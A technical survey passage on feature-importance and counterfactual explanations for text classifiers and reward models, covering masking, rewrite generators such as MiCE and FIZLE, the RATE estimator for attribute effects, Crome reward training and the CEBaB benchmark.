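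Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already explained how this distorts importance scores. Suppose someone trains BERT on a dictionary of positive and negative words, to rate single words. The importance of "terrible" is then f(terrible) − f(mask), where f is the predicted probability that the input is negative. The mask symbol isn't in the dictionary, so f(mask) depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Two copies of the model might both rate "terrible" as 95% likely to be negative, while one rates the mask at 50% and the other at 90%. The word's importance would then be 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about it.

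Hooker and colleagues objected earlier that nobody can tell whether a model does worse because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues think the cause is clear for a single trained model, since the analyst replaced some words and the output changed. They object instead that a score that depends on the random start of training does not reflect what the model learned from data, even though people expect it to.

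They also compared five ways of removing words, using BERT and RoBERTa models that classified film reviews and pairs of sentences. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and treated a loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were off-distribution. Replacing words with the mask symbol and hiding them from the model's attention mechanism worked best. Averaging the model's predictions over likely replacements from BERT was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it was the only method that used real words. But accuracy may be a poor guide here, because a fluent replacement can change a text's meaning and therefore its correct label.

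Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made models up to 22.9 points more accurate when words were missing. It also made explanations look worse on a common test, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. For explanations from LIME on a set of yes-or-no questions, the average fall was 52 points with ordinary models and 36 with the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues think ordinary models did better partly because off-distribution inputs can more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. But a model that has learned to handle missing words would also lose less confidence.

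Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refined the remedy. They left half of the training texts in each batch intact and masked from none to all of the words in the others. They also added a statistical test for whether masked inputs are still off-distribution. Importance scores based on masking became consistently more faithful. But a customer who can only query a finished model can't use either remedy.

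Most language models today are autoregressive: they learn by predicting the next word, and their training usually doesn't include a mask symbol. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Google's small model Gemma-2b, one they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews and the standard instruction-following version. In each text, they replaced the 10–50% of words that each of three methods ranked as most important. They counted a text as off-distribution if the model predicted its words less well than those of 99% of real examples.

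| What replaced the important words | Off-distribution for the fine-tuned model | Off-distribution for the instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| A mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| A symbol for unknown words | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Nothing, but the model's attention skips the words | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| New words from a trained editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

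Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that this test relies on a model's general knowledge of ordinary language, which fine-tuning weakens. The low figures for the fine-tuned model therefore don't prove that masking is harmless.

They then ranked six importance methods by how few words had to change to reverse the label. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar no matter what replaced the words. For the instruction-following model, three editors gave similar rankings, but the cruder replacements did not. An analyst who deletes words and one who masks them could therefore disagree about which method best explains the same model.

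### Substituting other words

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) describes how researchers moved from attacking classifiers to explaining them. HotFlip, an attack from 2018, uses the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small internal changes, to estimate the effect of each possible replacement. It then tries promising combinations until the label changes. HotFlip doesn't check whether the result makes sense, so it could replace "terrible" in the review with any word. CLOSS, from 2021, considers only words that a language model finds plausible in that position. It also uses Shapley values to measure how much each replacement adds when combined with others.

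MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), also from 2021, fills several gaps together:

1. Rank the words by the size of the classifier's gradients.
2. Mask some of the highest-ranked words.
3. Have a language model fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite label.
4. Submit the result to the classifier. If the label has changed, try masking fewer words, and otherwise mask more.

The language model in the third step must first learn to write text that fits a given label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained similar editors of their own by hiding 5–50% of the words in labelled texts and having the editors restore them. If such an editor is given a negative review with missing words and the label "positive", it tends to fill the gaps with praise.

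MiCE changes "terrible" in the review to "pretty" and "trash" to "genius". BERT rates the result as positive with 99.92% confidence. The text is odd, though, because the reviewer now calls the film "pure genius" but is still "screwed up" by it. Methods that fill gaps often leave such remnants because they rewrite only the words they have masked. MiCE also needs the classifier's gradients, which a customer usually can't get.

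### Trained editors and prompts

Polyjuice, from 2021, rewrites a text without using the classifier, so its changes may not affect the label. Its developers trained GPT-2 on pairs of original and altered sentences, each with a code for the kind of change, such as negation. Given the review and the negation code, Polyjuice might produce "it's not terrible". It can also lose part of the input. When McAleese and Keane gave it questions paired with possible answers, it often returned only a question.

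Larger models need only a prompt to write counterfactual text. FIZLE, from 2024, prompts a model such as GPT-4 to make the smallest change that would reverse the label. In a two-stage version, the model first lists the important words and then edits as few of them as possible. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prompt with one worked example. They took the rewrites by an expert and a crowd worker from existing datasets. In the last column below, each inserted, deleted or replaced word counts as one edit.

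| Who or what rewrote the review | "terrible" | "trash" | "screwed up from it" | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | pretty | genius | unchanged | 2 |
| Expert | incredible | gold | pumped up from it | 3 |
| Llama 2 | a masterpiece | brilliance | in awe from it | 5 |
| Crowd worker | incredible | gold | hype about it | 5 |

BERT rated all four as positive with more than 99% confidence. The last three are more coherent because they also replace "screwed up". But MiCE's version explains the classifier better because it shows that the label can change while that phrase stays. The other three don't show whether the phrase mattered.

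### Changing numbers instead of words

A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change gradually, so a search can follow the classifier's gradients, as Wachter and colleagues do for entries in a table. The full version of CLOSS adjusts a text's embeddings until the label changes, then has a language model suggest words that fit them. According to McAleese and Keane, skipping the adjustment leads to more failures but more natural text.

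GBDA, an attack from 2021, adjusts the probability of each possible word at each position and then samples a text. It penalises unnatural language and changes of meaning. In the review, it changes the description of the film from "terrible" to "complicated" and changes 17 years to 30.

Both methods need access to the classifier's internals. An adjusted embedding usually doesn't match any real word, so converting it back into text can undo the change of label. The change from 17 to 30 was probably pointless, but some classifiers do react to irrelevant details, and an editor that makes only sensible changes would never reveal this.

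### What counts as a good rewrite

Researchers usually judge rewrites by four qualities:

- Validity: whether the label changes. The share of rewrites that achieve this is the flip rate.
- Edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, often divided by the length of the original. For the review, this is 2/25 = 0.08 for MiCE and 5/25 = 0.20 for Llama 2.
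- Fluency: whether the text reads naturally. A common measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wi | earlier words)), where wi is the i-th of n words and p is its probability according to a language model, typically GPT-2. A perplexity of 50 means that the words were as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.
- Plausibility: whether somebody could really have written the text in that setting.

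Plausibility is the hardest to measure. McAleese and Keane use perplexity for it too, but a fluent sentence can still be implausible. For example, no central bank would announce that it had raised interest rates to encourage borrowing.

Nguyen and colleagues compared these measures on 488 film reviews. CREST, in the third row, resembles MiCE but uses a separate model to choose which words to mask. Another language model, Mistral-7B, rated the quality of the texts.

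| Method | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99% | 0.20 | 62 | 3.84 |
| GBDA | 97% | 0.25 | 85 | 3.38 |
| CREST | 71% | 0.33 | 44 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2 | 66% | 0.23 | 41 | 4.02 |
| Crowd workers | 81% | 0.16 | 56 | 4.09 |
| Experts | 84% | 0.14 | 47 | 4.02 |

MiCE and GBDA, which have access to the classifier while editing, changed the label most often but produced the least natural text by perplexity. People made the smallest edits but failed to change the label in about a sixth of cases or more. These failures were probably often classifier errors, since the classifier was only 89% accurate on this dataset. If an expert turns a negative review into a clearly positive one and the label stays negative, the classifier is wrong. A method with a 99% flip rate may be exploiting such errors, which is useful for studying how the classifier behaves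 but not for producing a typical positive review.

The quality ratings also need some caution because, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, language models tend to give each other's writing higher ratings. In a second test, the classifier read pairs of sentences from the SNLI dataset and had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Mistral-7B gave Llama 2's rewrites an average rating of 4.25, compared with 4.15 for rewrites by people. Llama 2's rewrites were also more predictable to GPT-2.

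The ratings also depended on the label. Llama 2's pairs got 4.29 for cohesiveness when one sentence implied the other, but 2.01 when the sentences contradicted each other. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the ratings are sensible. But it also means that a method gets a lower rating when it correctly writes a contradiction.

### Search against prompting

McAleese and Keane compared older search methods with prompted models, using BERT classifiers and 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. One contains short film reviews, and in the other, QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, so higher values mean smaller changes. FIZLE used GPT-4 Turbo.

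| Method | Reviews: flip rate | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, one stage | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, two stages | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

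GPT-4 Turbo did well on the reviews, where it is easy to guess which words matter to the classifier, but badly on QNLI. Asking it to list the important words first lowered its flip rate there even further. McAleese and Keane suggest that for datasets like QNLI, it isn't always possible to tell which words matter without the classifier's gradients.

Later results suggest that gradients may not be necessary. In *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) tried two ways of guiding a prompted model. One is to list the words with the largest gradients in the prompt. The other is to request several rewrites, run the classifier on each, and choose the one that changes the label with the fewest edits. Of the four review rewrites in the earlier table, this method would choose MiCE's. The table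 shows flip rates for the same kinds of film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs as in CEval.

| Model | Reviews: no guidance | Reviews: word list | Reviews: best of 5 | SNLI: no guidance | SNLI: word list | SNLI: best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 78% | 86% | 94% | 41% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 93% | 94% | 99% | 45% | 40% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 97% | 99% | 50% | 44% | 75% |

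The word list helped a little on reviews and not at all on SNLI. The models did follow it, changing 70–75% of the listed words instead of 40% or less, but sometimes they just deleted a word or replaced it with a synonym. The words that best explain the current label may also not be the ones that need to change to produce a different label.

Picking the best of several rewrites worked much better. With ten attempts per pair, Llama 3.1 nearly matched MiCE's 85% on SNLI. It also made smaller edits to the reviews, changing an average of 35 words or word fragments instead of 46. Choosing the best rewrite requires only the classifier's labels, so a customer or journalist can do it.

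Some of the improvement comes from having more attempts. If each attempt on SNLI had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.7% of the time. The actual rate is 84%, so some pairs must be much harder than others, and asking for more rewrites of those may not help much.

### Whose idea of a negative review?

A prompted model may produce good counterfactuals by relying on the usual meaning of "negative review", without having learned anything about the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so that it was right only 17% of the time. This classifier would probably rate the review of the "terrible" film as positive, and praising the film would be the way to get a negative rating. A generator that relies on the usual meaning would add more insults instead.

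The prompts included an example with the swapped labels, but the flip rates still fell:

| Model | Word list: ordinary classifier | Word list: swapped labels | Best of 5: ordinary classifier | Best of 5: swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 86% | 16% | 94% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 94% | 28% | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 38% | 99% | 79% |

The ordinary classifier was BERT, so part of the difference could come from the type of classifier. A logistic regression with the correct labels would have been a better comparison. But the drops are large, and I doubt that the type of classifier explains most of them.

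Checking each rewrite with the classifier ensures that the accepted ones change the label, but the generator may still fail to propose changes that seem irrelevant to a human reader. Suppose a recruitment model penalises any CV that mentions lacrosse. A generator prompted to make a CV more attractive will probably add qualifications and leave the mention of lacrosse in place. The analyst may then find several valid counterfactuals and still miss the most important fact about the model. Combining prompted rewrites with a cruder search that also tries senseless changes would reduce this risk.

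### Specialist texts and other languages

Film reviews are easy to work with because they use everyday vocabulary. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) tested three types of generators on central bank statements, with large language models as the classifiers. Experts and non-experts both preferred methods that made minimal changes, which fits Kuhl and colleagues' finding that the closest counterfactuals were the most helpful in their game. But the generators may not have handled the specialist vocabulary well enough to write plausible explanations.

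The generators in the tables above all date from July 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably write more fluently and may follow swapped labels better, just as GPT-4o mini followed them better than Llama 2. But even a model that wrote perfect text would have to query the classifier to learn its quirks.

Those tests also used only English texts. Benoit Cea (2026) points out in a thesis that researchers have developed most methods for English, and that their measures of minimality don't account for the subject matter. Grammar affects these measures too. Changing "film" to "documentary" in "The film is bad" takes one edit. In Spanish, changing "La película es mala" to "El documental es malo" takes three, because the article and the adjective must agree with the noun. A method that minimises edits would therefore be less likely to make this change in Spanish than in English, although the meaning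 changes by the same amount.

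## Measuring the effect of a concept when rewrites are imperfect

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores the quality of a response to a prompt. A developer may want to know whether the reward model gives higher scores to longer or more cheerful responses. To find out, the developer has to change one concept in many texts, keep everything else the same, and measure the average change in score, because a rewrite that reverses one decision doesn't show the average effect.

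The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the concept and the values to compare, such as negative and positive sentiment.
2. Draw a causal graph of the concept and the other things the texts convey.
3. Use the graph to decide what must stay the same when the concept changes.
4. Obtain pairs of texts that differ in the concept.
5. Submit both texts in each pair to the model and average the differences in output.

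The concept needs to be named carefully because different wordings can measure the effects of different attributes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give the example of telling a rewriter to make a text "more helpful" or "more helpful, with additional relevant information". Some texts also have no clear value of the concept. One response in their data contained a neutral question about folding clothes, which two rewrites for sentiment turned into a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues used only datasets in which nearly every text has a clear value.

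### Comparing texts with and without the concept

An analyst with labelled texts could skip the graph and the pairs, and simply compare average scores. If R is the reward and W is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for the others, this naive estimate is

(average R where W = 1) − (average R where W = 0).

Suppose sentiment has no effect on a reward model's score, but sloppy writing lowers it by 2 points. Of 100 positive film reviews, 20 are sloppy, and of 100 negative ones, 60 are. The average scores are −0.4 and −1.2, so positive sentiment appears to add 0.8 points when it actually adds nothing. Collecting more reviews won't correct this error if negative reviews are still sloppy more often.

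The journalist made the same mistake about the lender. The mistake is harder to correct with text because texts differ in more ways than anyone can list, so analysts try to build the pairs themselves.

### Prompts that fix confounders

Gat and colleagues use a language model to generate each rewrite and base its instructions on the causal graph. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. It can also say that the change may affect the mediators. To estimate the direct effect, an analyst asks the model to hold the mediators fixed too.

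In their example, a patient writes to a doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste, and a classifier estimates which disease she has. One disease causes both coughing and loss of taste, so taste is a confounder. A bad cough can itself make the throat sore, so the sore throat is a mediator. To measure the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms fixed, and it rewrote only the description of the cough. To measure the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and added that a cough could affect the throat. In one of the resulting messages, the throat was about as sore as before, and in another it was only slightly sore.

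Both are reasonable, because a milder cough may or may not relieve the throat. The total effect averages over the two possibilities, so the analyst needs several rewrites in the right proportions. Suppose a milder cough would relieve the throat in 70% of patients, but only 4 of 10 rewrites relieve it. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the rewrites by the true probabilities, so each of the 4 would get a weight of 1.75 and each of the other 6 a weight of 0.5. They leave this to future work, and it requires medical data that neither the classifier nor the rewriter supplies. The analyst also needs a causal graph, which usually comes from an expert.

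### Matching with existing texts

Rewriting every text can be too slow or expensive, and privacy rules may forbid sending the texts to another company's model. Statisticians have long used an alternative called matching, which here means finding an existing text that has a different value of the concept but is similar in the other relevant respects. For the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", Gat and colleagues give the match "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." Both reviews praise the food and the surroundings, but they differ on the service. A review that praised the service but complained about the food would be a bad match, because food also affects the rating.

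To find matches automatically, they train a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar lists are good matches. The training ranks four kinds of text, from best to worst:

- a rewrite of the original that changes only the intended concept;
- an existing text with the right values of the other concepts;
- a rewrite of the original that changes the wrong concept;
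- an existing text with the wrong values.

A rewrite that changes the wrong concept shares nearly all its words with the original, so it can look like an excellent match. When the researchers left such rewrites out of the training, the matcher often ranked them above valid matches. A language model writes the training examples, but the finished matcher runs without one and is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

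A match also differs from the original in length, wording and choice of dish, so any single comparison is noisy. Averaging over the K best matches reduces the noise:

estimate = (1/K) Σ [f(match k) − f(x)].

But each additional match is less similar to the original. In tests on restaurant reviews, the matcher's error fell until it used about 20 matches, then rose, and with about 100 it was as large as with a single match. Prompted rewrites were more accurate than matches, and averaging ten rewrites per text improved their accuracy too.

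Averaging can't remove an error that all the rewrites share. If GPT-4 corrects the spelling in all ten, the average includes the full effect of better spelling.

### Rewriting twice

Gat and colleagues propose that explanation methods should at least be order-faithful, meaning that whenever a method ranks one concept's effect above another's, the true average effects are in the same order. They prove that approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, whereas a method that uses only observed data can fail it, since a hidden confounder could reverse the true order without changing the data. But the proof requires the model's average output to be the same for approximate counterfactuals as for true ones. A rewriter that also tidies every text it edits breaks this condition if the model responds to tidiness.

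Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, whatever else the prompt asks for. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w, and y(w) for the perfect counterfactual. The error in the reward is

ε = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w)).

No one can measure ε, because y(w) is unavailable. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) instead puts the same kind of error on both sides of the comparison. It rewrites each text to have the other value of the attribute, rewrites the result back to the original value, and compares the two rewrites.

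| Method | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| RATE | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The average within each column is the effect among texts that have the attribute or among those that lack it. Averaging the two columns, weighted by their numbers of texts, gives the average effect across all texts. RATE never uses the original text's score. In 2024, rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

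Their published example uses an attribute that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They misspelt 30% of the words in the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", which starts with a consonant but also has no typos, and got −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great", again without typos, and also got −5.6. The apparent effects of starting with a vowel are

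one rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
RATE: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Another review started with a consonant and had no typos. Its three rewards were −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the effect is 0 with one rewrite and −0.1 with two. Averaged over the two reviews, the effect is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with RATE. The naive comparison of the two originals gives −2.4.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides a text's properties into the attribute W, the properties Z that a rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and the other properties ξ that it may change (such as the spelling). The proof needs two assumptions.

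- **The errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Each rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whether it is adding the attribute or removing it.
- **The reward is additive.** It has the form R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so a typo costs the same in every kind of text.

Take a text that has the attribute, with Z = z and ξ = v. The first rewrite removes the attribute and gets the reward A(0, z) + B(ξ1). The second restores it and gets A(1, z) + B(ξ2). The difference is

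A(1, z) − A(0, z) + B(ξ2) − B(ξ1).

Because ξ1 and ξ2 come from the same distribution, the last two terms average to zero. The true effect for this text is

[A(1, z) + B(v)] − [A(0, z) + B(v)] = A(1, z) − A(0, z),

so RATE is right on average. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same mistake twice, only mistakes worth the same on average. If the rewards are bounded and the texts are a random sample, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts.

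By the same algebra, one rewrite per text is enough if the sample has equal numbers of texts with and without the attribute and the two groups were equally tidy to start with. For a text that has the attribute, the single-rewrite difference is the true effect plus B(v) − B(ξ1). For a text that lacks it, the error has the opposite sign, so the two groups' errors cancel in the average. If one group was tidier, the average is off by half the gap in B(v) between them. In the example of the 200 reviews, that gap was 0.8 points, so one tidy rewrite of each review would have given an effect of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the naive method and 0 for RATE.

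### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel experiment with different proportions of misspelt words, using the open reward model FsfairX. The true effect should stay near zero at every proportion. As the proportion of typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

Next they used a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of review length, which should also be close to zero. They drew eleven samples of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short, so a naive comparison of long reviews with short ones was also a comparison of positive reviews with negative ones. The naive estimate varied widely across the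 samples. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate barely changed.

A method that always returned zero would pass both tests, so the paper also estimates the effect of an attribute that should matter, helpfulness, on a reward model called ArmoRM. When helpful responses were made more likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. Nobody knows the true size of this effect, so the test can only check that the estimate is steady.

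### What reward models respond to

When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that "length bias", the often-reported tendency of reward models to favour long responses, may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

They print the ArmoRM scores of eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of questions that people asked on Reddit. The averages show how the artefact can arise:

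| Originals | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (short again) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (long again) |

The short answers gained 0.029 when GPT-4o lengthened them but lost only 0.004 when it shortened them again, so most of the gain came from something other than length. Tidier writing is a likely cause, since one of the originals had no capital letters. Averaged over all eight answers, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect reliably, but the pattern agrees with the full results.

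Developers at NCSOFT tried to remove several biases from FsfairX, including length bias, to make a new reward model. Measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than the naive method suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general danger, because reward models have several biases at once and correcting one redirects the pressure of training towards the others.

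Later results for length vary with the model and the kind of text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used mathematics questions because a language model can pad correct answers to them without making the answers wrong. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored the padded answers higher, but state-of-the-art ones sometimes scored them lower. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave longer mathematical answers lower scores. But it compared existing answers of different lengths, and harder problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead found that models of human preferences were skewed towards length, as well as towards jargon, vagueness and flattery.

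### When the errors do not cancel

RATE removes the effect of typos because GPT-4o corrects them whether it is adding or removing the attribute, but it can't remove a change that always accompanies the attribute. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives a point for each worked example. The rewriter cuts two examples when asked to shorten an answer that has three, then adds two new ones when asked to lengthen the result. RATE then estimates the effect of length as 2 points. Further rewrites would give the same result, because the longer version always has two more examples.

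One of the published rewrites for sentiment probably has this problem. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do. GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it to be positive again raised the score to 0.109, so RATE attributes the difference of 0.070 to sentiment. But the negative version was also a bad answer to the question, and may have been false.

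The assumption that the reward is additive can fail too. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Writing | Short answer | Long answer | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Messy | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If half the original answers are messy, the average effect of length is zero. But GPT-4o tidies every answer, so RATE compares tidy long answers with tidy short ones and estimates the effect as +1. That estimate is correct for answers as GPT-4o would have written them, so it may suit a developer whose reward model will score only machine-written responses, but it would be wrong for a model that marks schoolchildren's essays.

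A rewriter might also change the text a little more on every pass. If each pass raised the reward by 0.3, RATE's estimate would be 0.3 too high for texts that had the attribute and 0.3 too low for those that lacked it. Comparing the first rewrite with a third can reveal this. Both have the same value of the attribute, so their average rewards should be the same if RATE's assumption about errors holds.

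Reber and colleagues say that RATE works if their assumptions hold, but they don't claim that rewriters satisfy them. They suggest testing RATE on new data by varying how strongly the attribute correlates with another feature, as they did with typos. This would show whether the untidiness of the original texts still affects the estimate, but it would miss both failures constructed above. The extra worked examples would add 2 points in every sample, and the tidied answers would give +1 however messy the originals were, so finding such problems requires examining the rewrites.

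### Accepting and rejecting rewrites

Researchers increasingly have a model check each rewrite before they use it. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, do this while mapping the concepts behind a language model's classifications. Suppose a patient writes "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", and the aim is to remove the sensitivity to light, which points to migraine. The model might propose "I feel a strong headache since this morning." It then labels all the concepts in the new text afresh, and the researchers accept the text only if

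- the target concept has changed in the intended direction, and
- no more than one or two other concepts have changed.

The allowance for other concepts permits changes that naturally follow from the intended one. If a rewrite fails a test, the model is told which one and tries again, up to five times. If every attempt fails, the researchers drop that rewrite and move on to the next concept.

They tested the method with Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model both wrote and labelled its texts, and they acknowledge that mistakes in one task can carry over to the other. If a model fails to detect that its rewrite makes a patient sound less educated, it will neither avoid the change nor report it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a different model for each task. Claude Opus changes every sign of a person's gender in a biography,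 including names inside email addresses, and Claude Sonnet judges the result, given only the input, the rewrite and the target. The two models may still make the same mistakes, since they come from the same company.

The checks can miss some errors in the rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other models' answers, divides these errors into unintended changes to the content that should affect the judgement and unintended changes to anything else. It requires only that both be small relative to the effect of the intended change. Measuring a weak effect therefore requires more accurate rewrites than measuring a strong one. An error of 0.05 hardly matters if the effect is 1, but it could account for all of an effect of 0.05.

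Rejecting rewrites also changes which texts the average describes. If a concept is easy to change in short reviews and hard to change in long ones, most accepted pairs will come from short reviews, and the estimate may not hold for long ones, so it helps to report how many rewrites passed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) measures this yield over all generated rewrites, and separately reports how often the target changed and how often everything else stayed the same.

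Even a perfect rewrite uses different words, and some models react to any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of each targeted edit with the effect of paraphrases that keep the meaning and change about as many words. In one medical case, this comparison gave no evidence that a language model was especially sensitive to the patient's gender. In a test of inferring people's occupations from their biographies, a small gender bias remained clearly significant. The comparison is still needed with RATE. Random reactions to wording cancel out in RATE's average, but a count of how many individual decisions changed would still include them.

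### Training on imperfect rewrites

Approximate counterfactuals can also help correct a reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce a training method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Crome starts from pairs of answers that people or models have already ranked. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

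These rewrites are imperfect in the usual way, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome deals with this by reusing the same two answers with an unrelated question. If both answers explain why the sky is blue and the question is now how to boil an egg, both are useless, and the training labels them a tie. The longer answer therefore earns nothing for its length, and nobody had to identify length as a problem or write another text. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), the penalty for a tied pair is

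−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The largest Gemma model, which scored answers in pairs, was 81.2% accurate on the RewardBench test with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. On a second test, which alters inputs without changing their meaning, the Crome version of this model did better than the other two on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But on RewardBench's hard chat questions, the Qwen model scored 61.7% with Crome and 64.8% with RRM.

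They also tried the more obvious way to teach a reward model to ignore style, which is to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions a tie. But a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. If it drops a necessary step from a proof, the reward model learns from the tie label that the step doesn't matter.

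## Testing explanations against known effects

Reber and colleagues could check RATE only where the correct answer was obvious. For example, a review's first letter shouldn't affect its score. Usually nobody knows the correct answer. Suppose an explanation method estimates that friendlier service adds half a star to a model's rating of a restaurant review. Checking this requires the review the same customer would have written after the same meal with a friendlier waiter, which doesn't exist. Researchers had therefore mostly compared explanation methods with each other, but methods that share a flaw can agree and all be wrong.

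Two benchmarks supply the missing texts. One uses texts written by people, and the other uses texts that a language model generated from a causal model with known equations. The best-performing methods differ between the two benchmarks.

### Reviews that people edited

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite each review as it would have read if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. A review could be positive or negative about an aspect, or not mention it. The originals and edits together made 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and five gave each text an overall rating of one to five stars.

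In the paper's simplified illustration, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. It gets two if the lobster is terrible, five if the waiter is friendly, and three if the restaurant is also noisy. These ratings show how much each aspect matters to human readers. To measure how much an aspect matters to a model, an analyst submits the original and edited reviews and subtracts one output from the other. The difference is the reference effect, which a good explanation method should predict without seeing the edited review.

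Abraham and colleagues tested several kinds of method:

- CONEXP compares the model's average output for reviews with different values of an aspect, so it gives the same estimate for every review.
- S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the output from all four aspects, then changes one of them.
- TCAV and ConceptSHAP look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that represents the concept, and measure how much the output depends on it.
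- INLP and CausaLM try to remove the concept from the internal numbers and see what changes.

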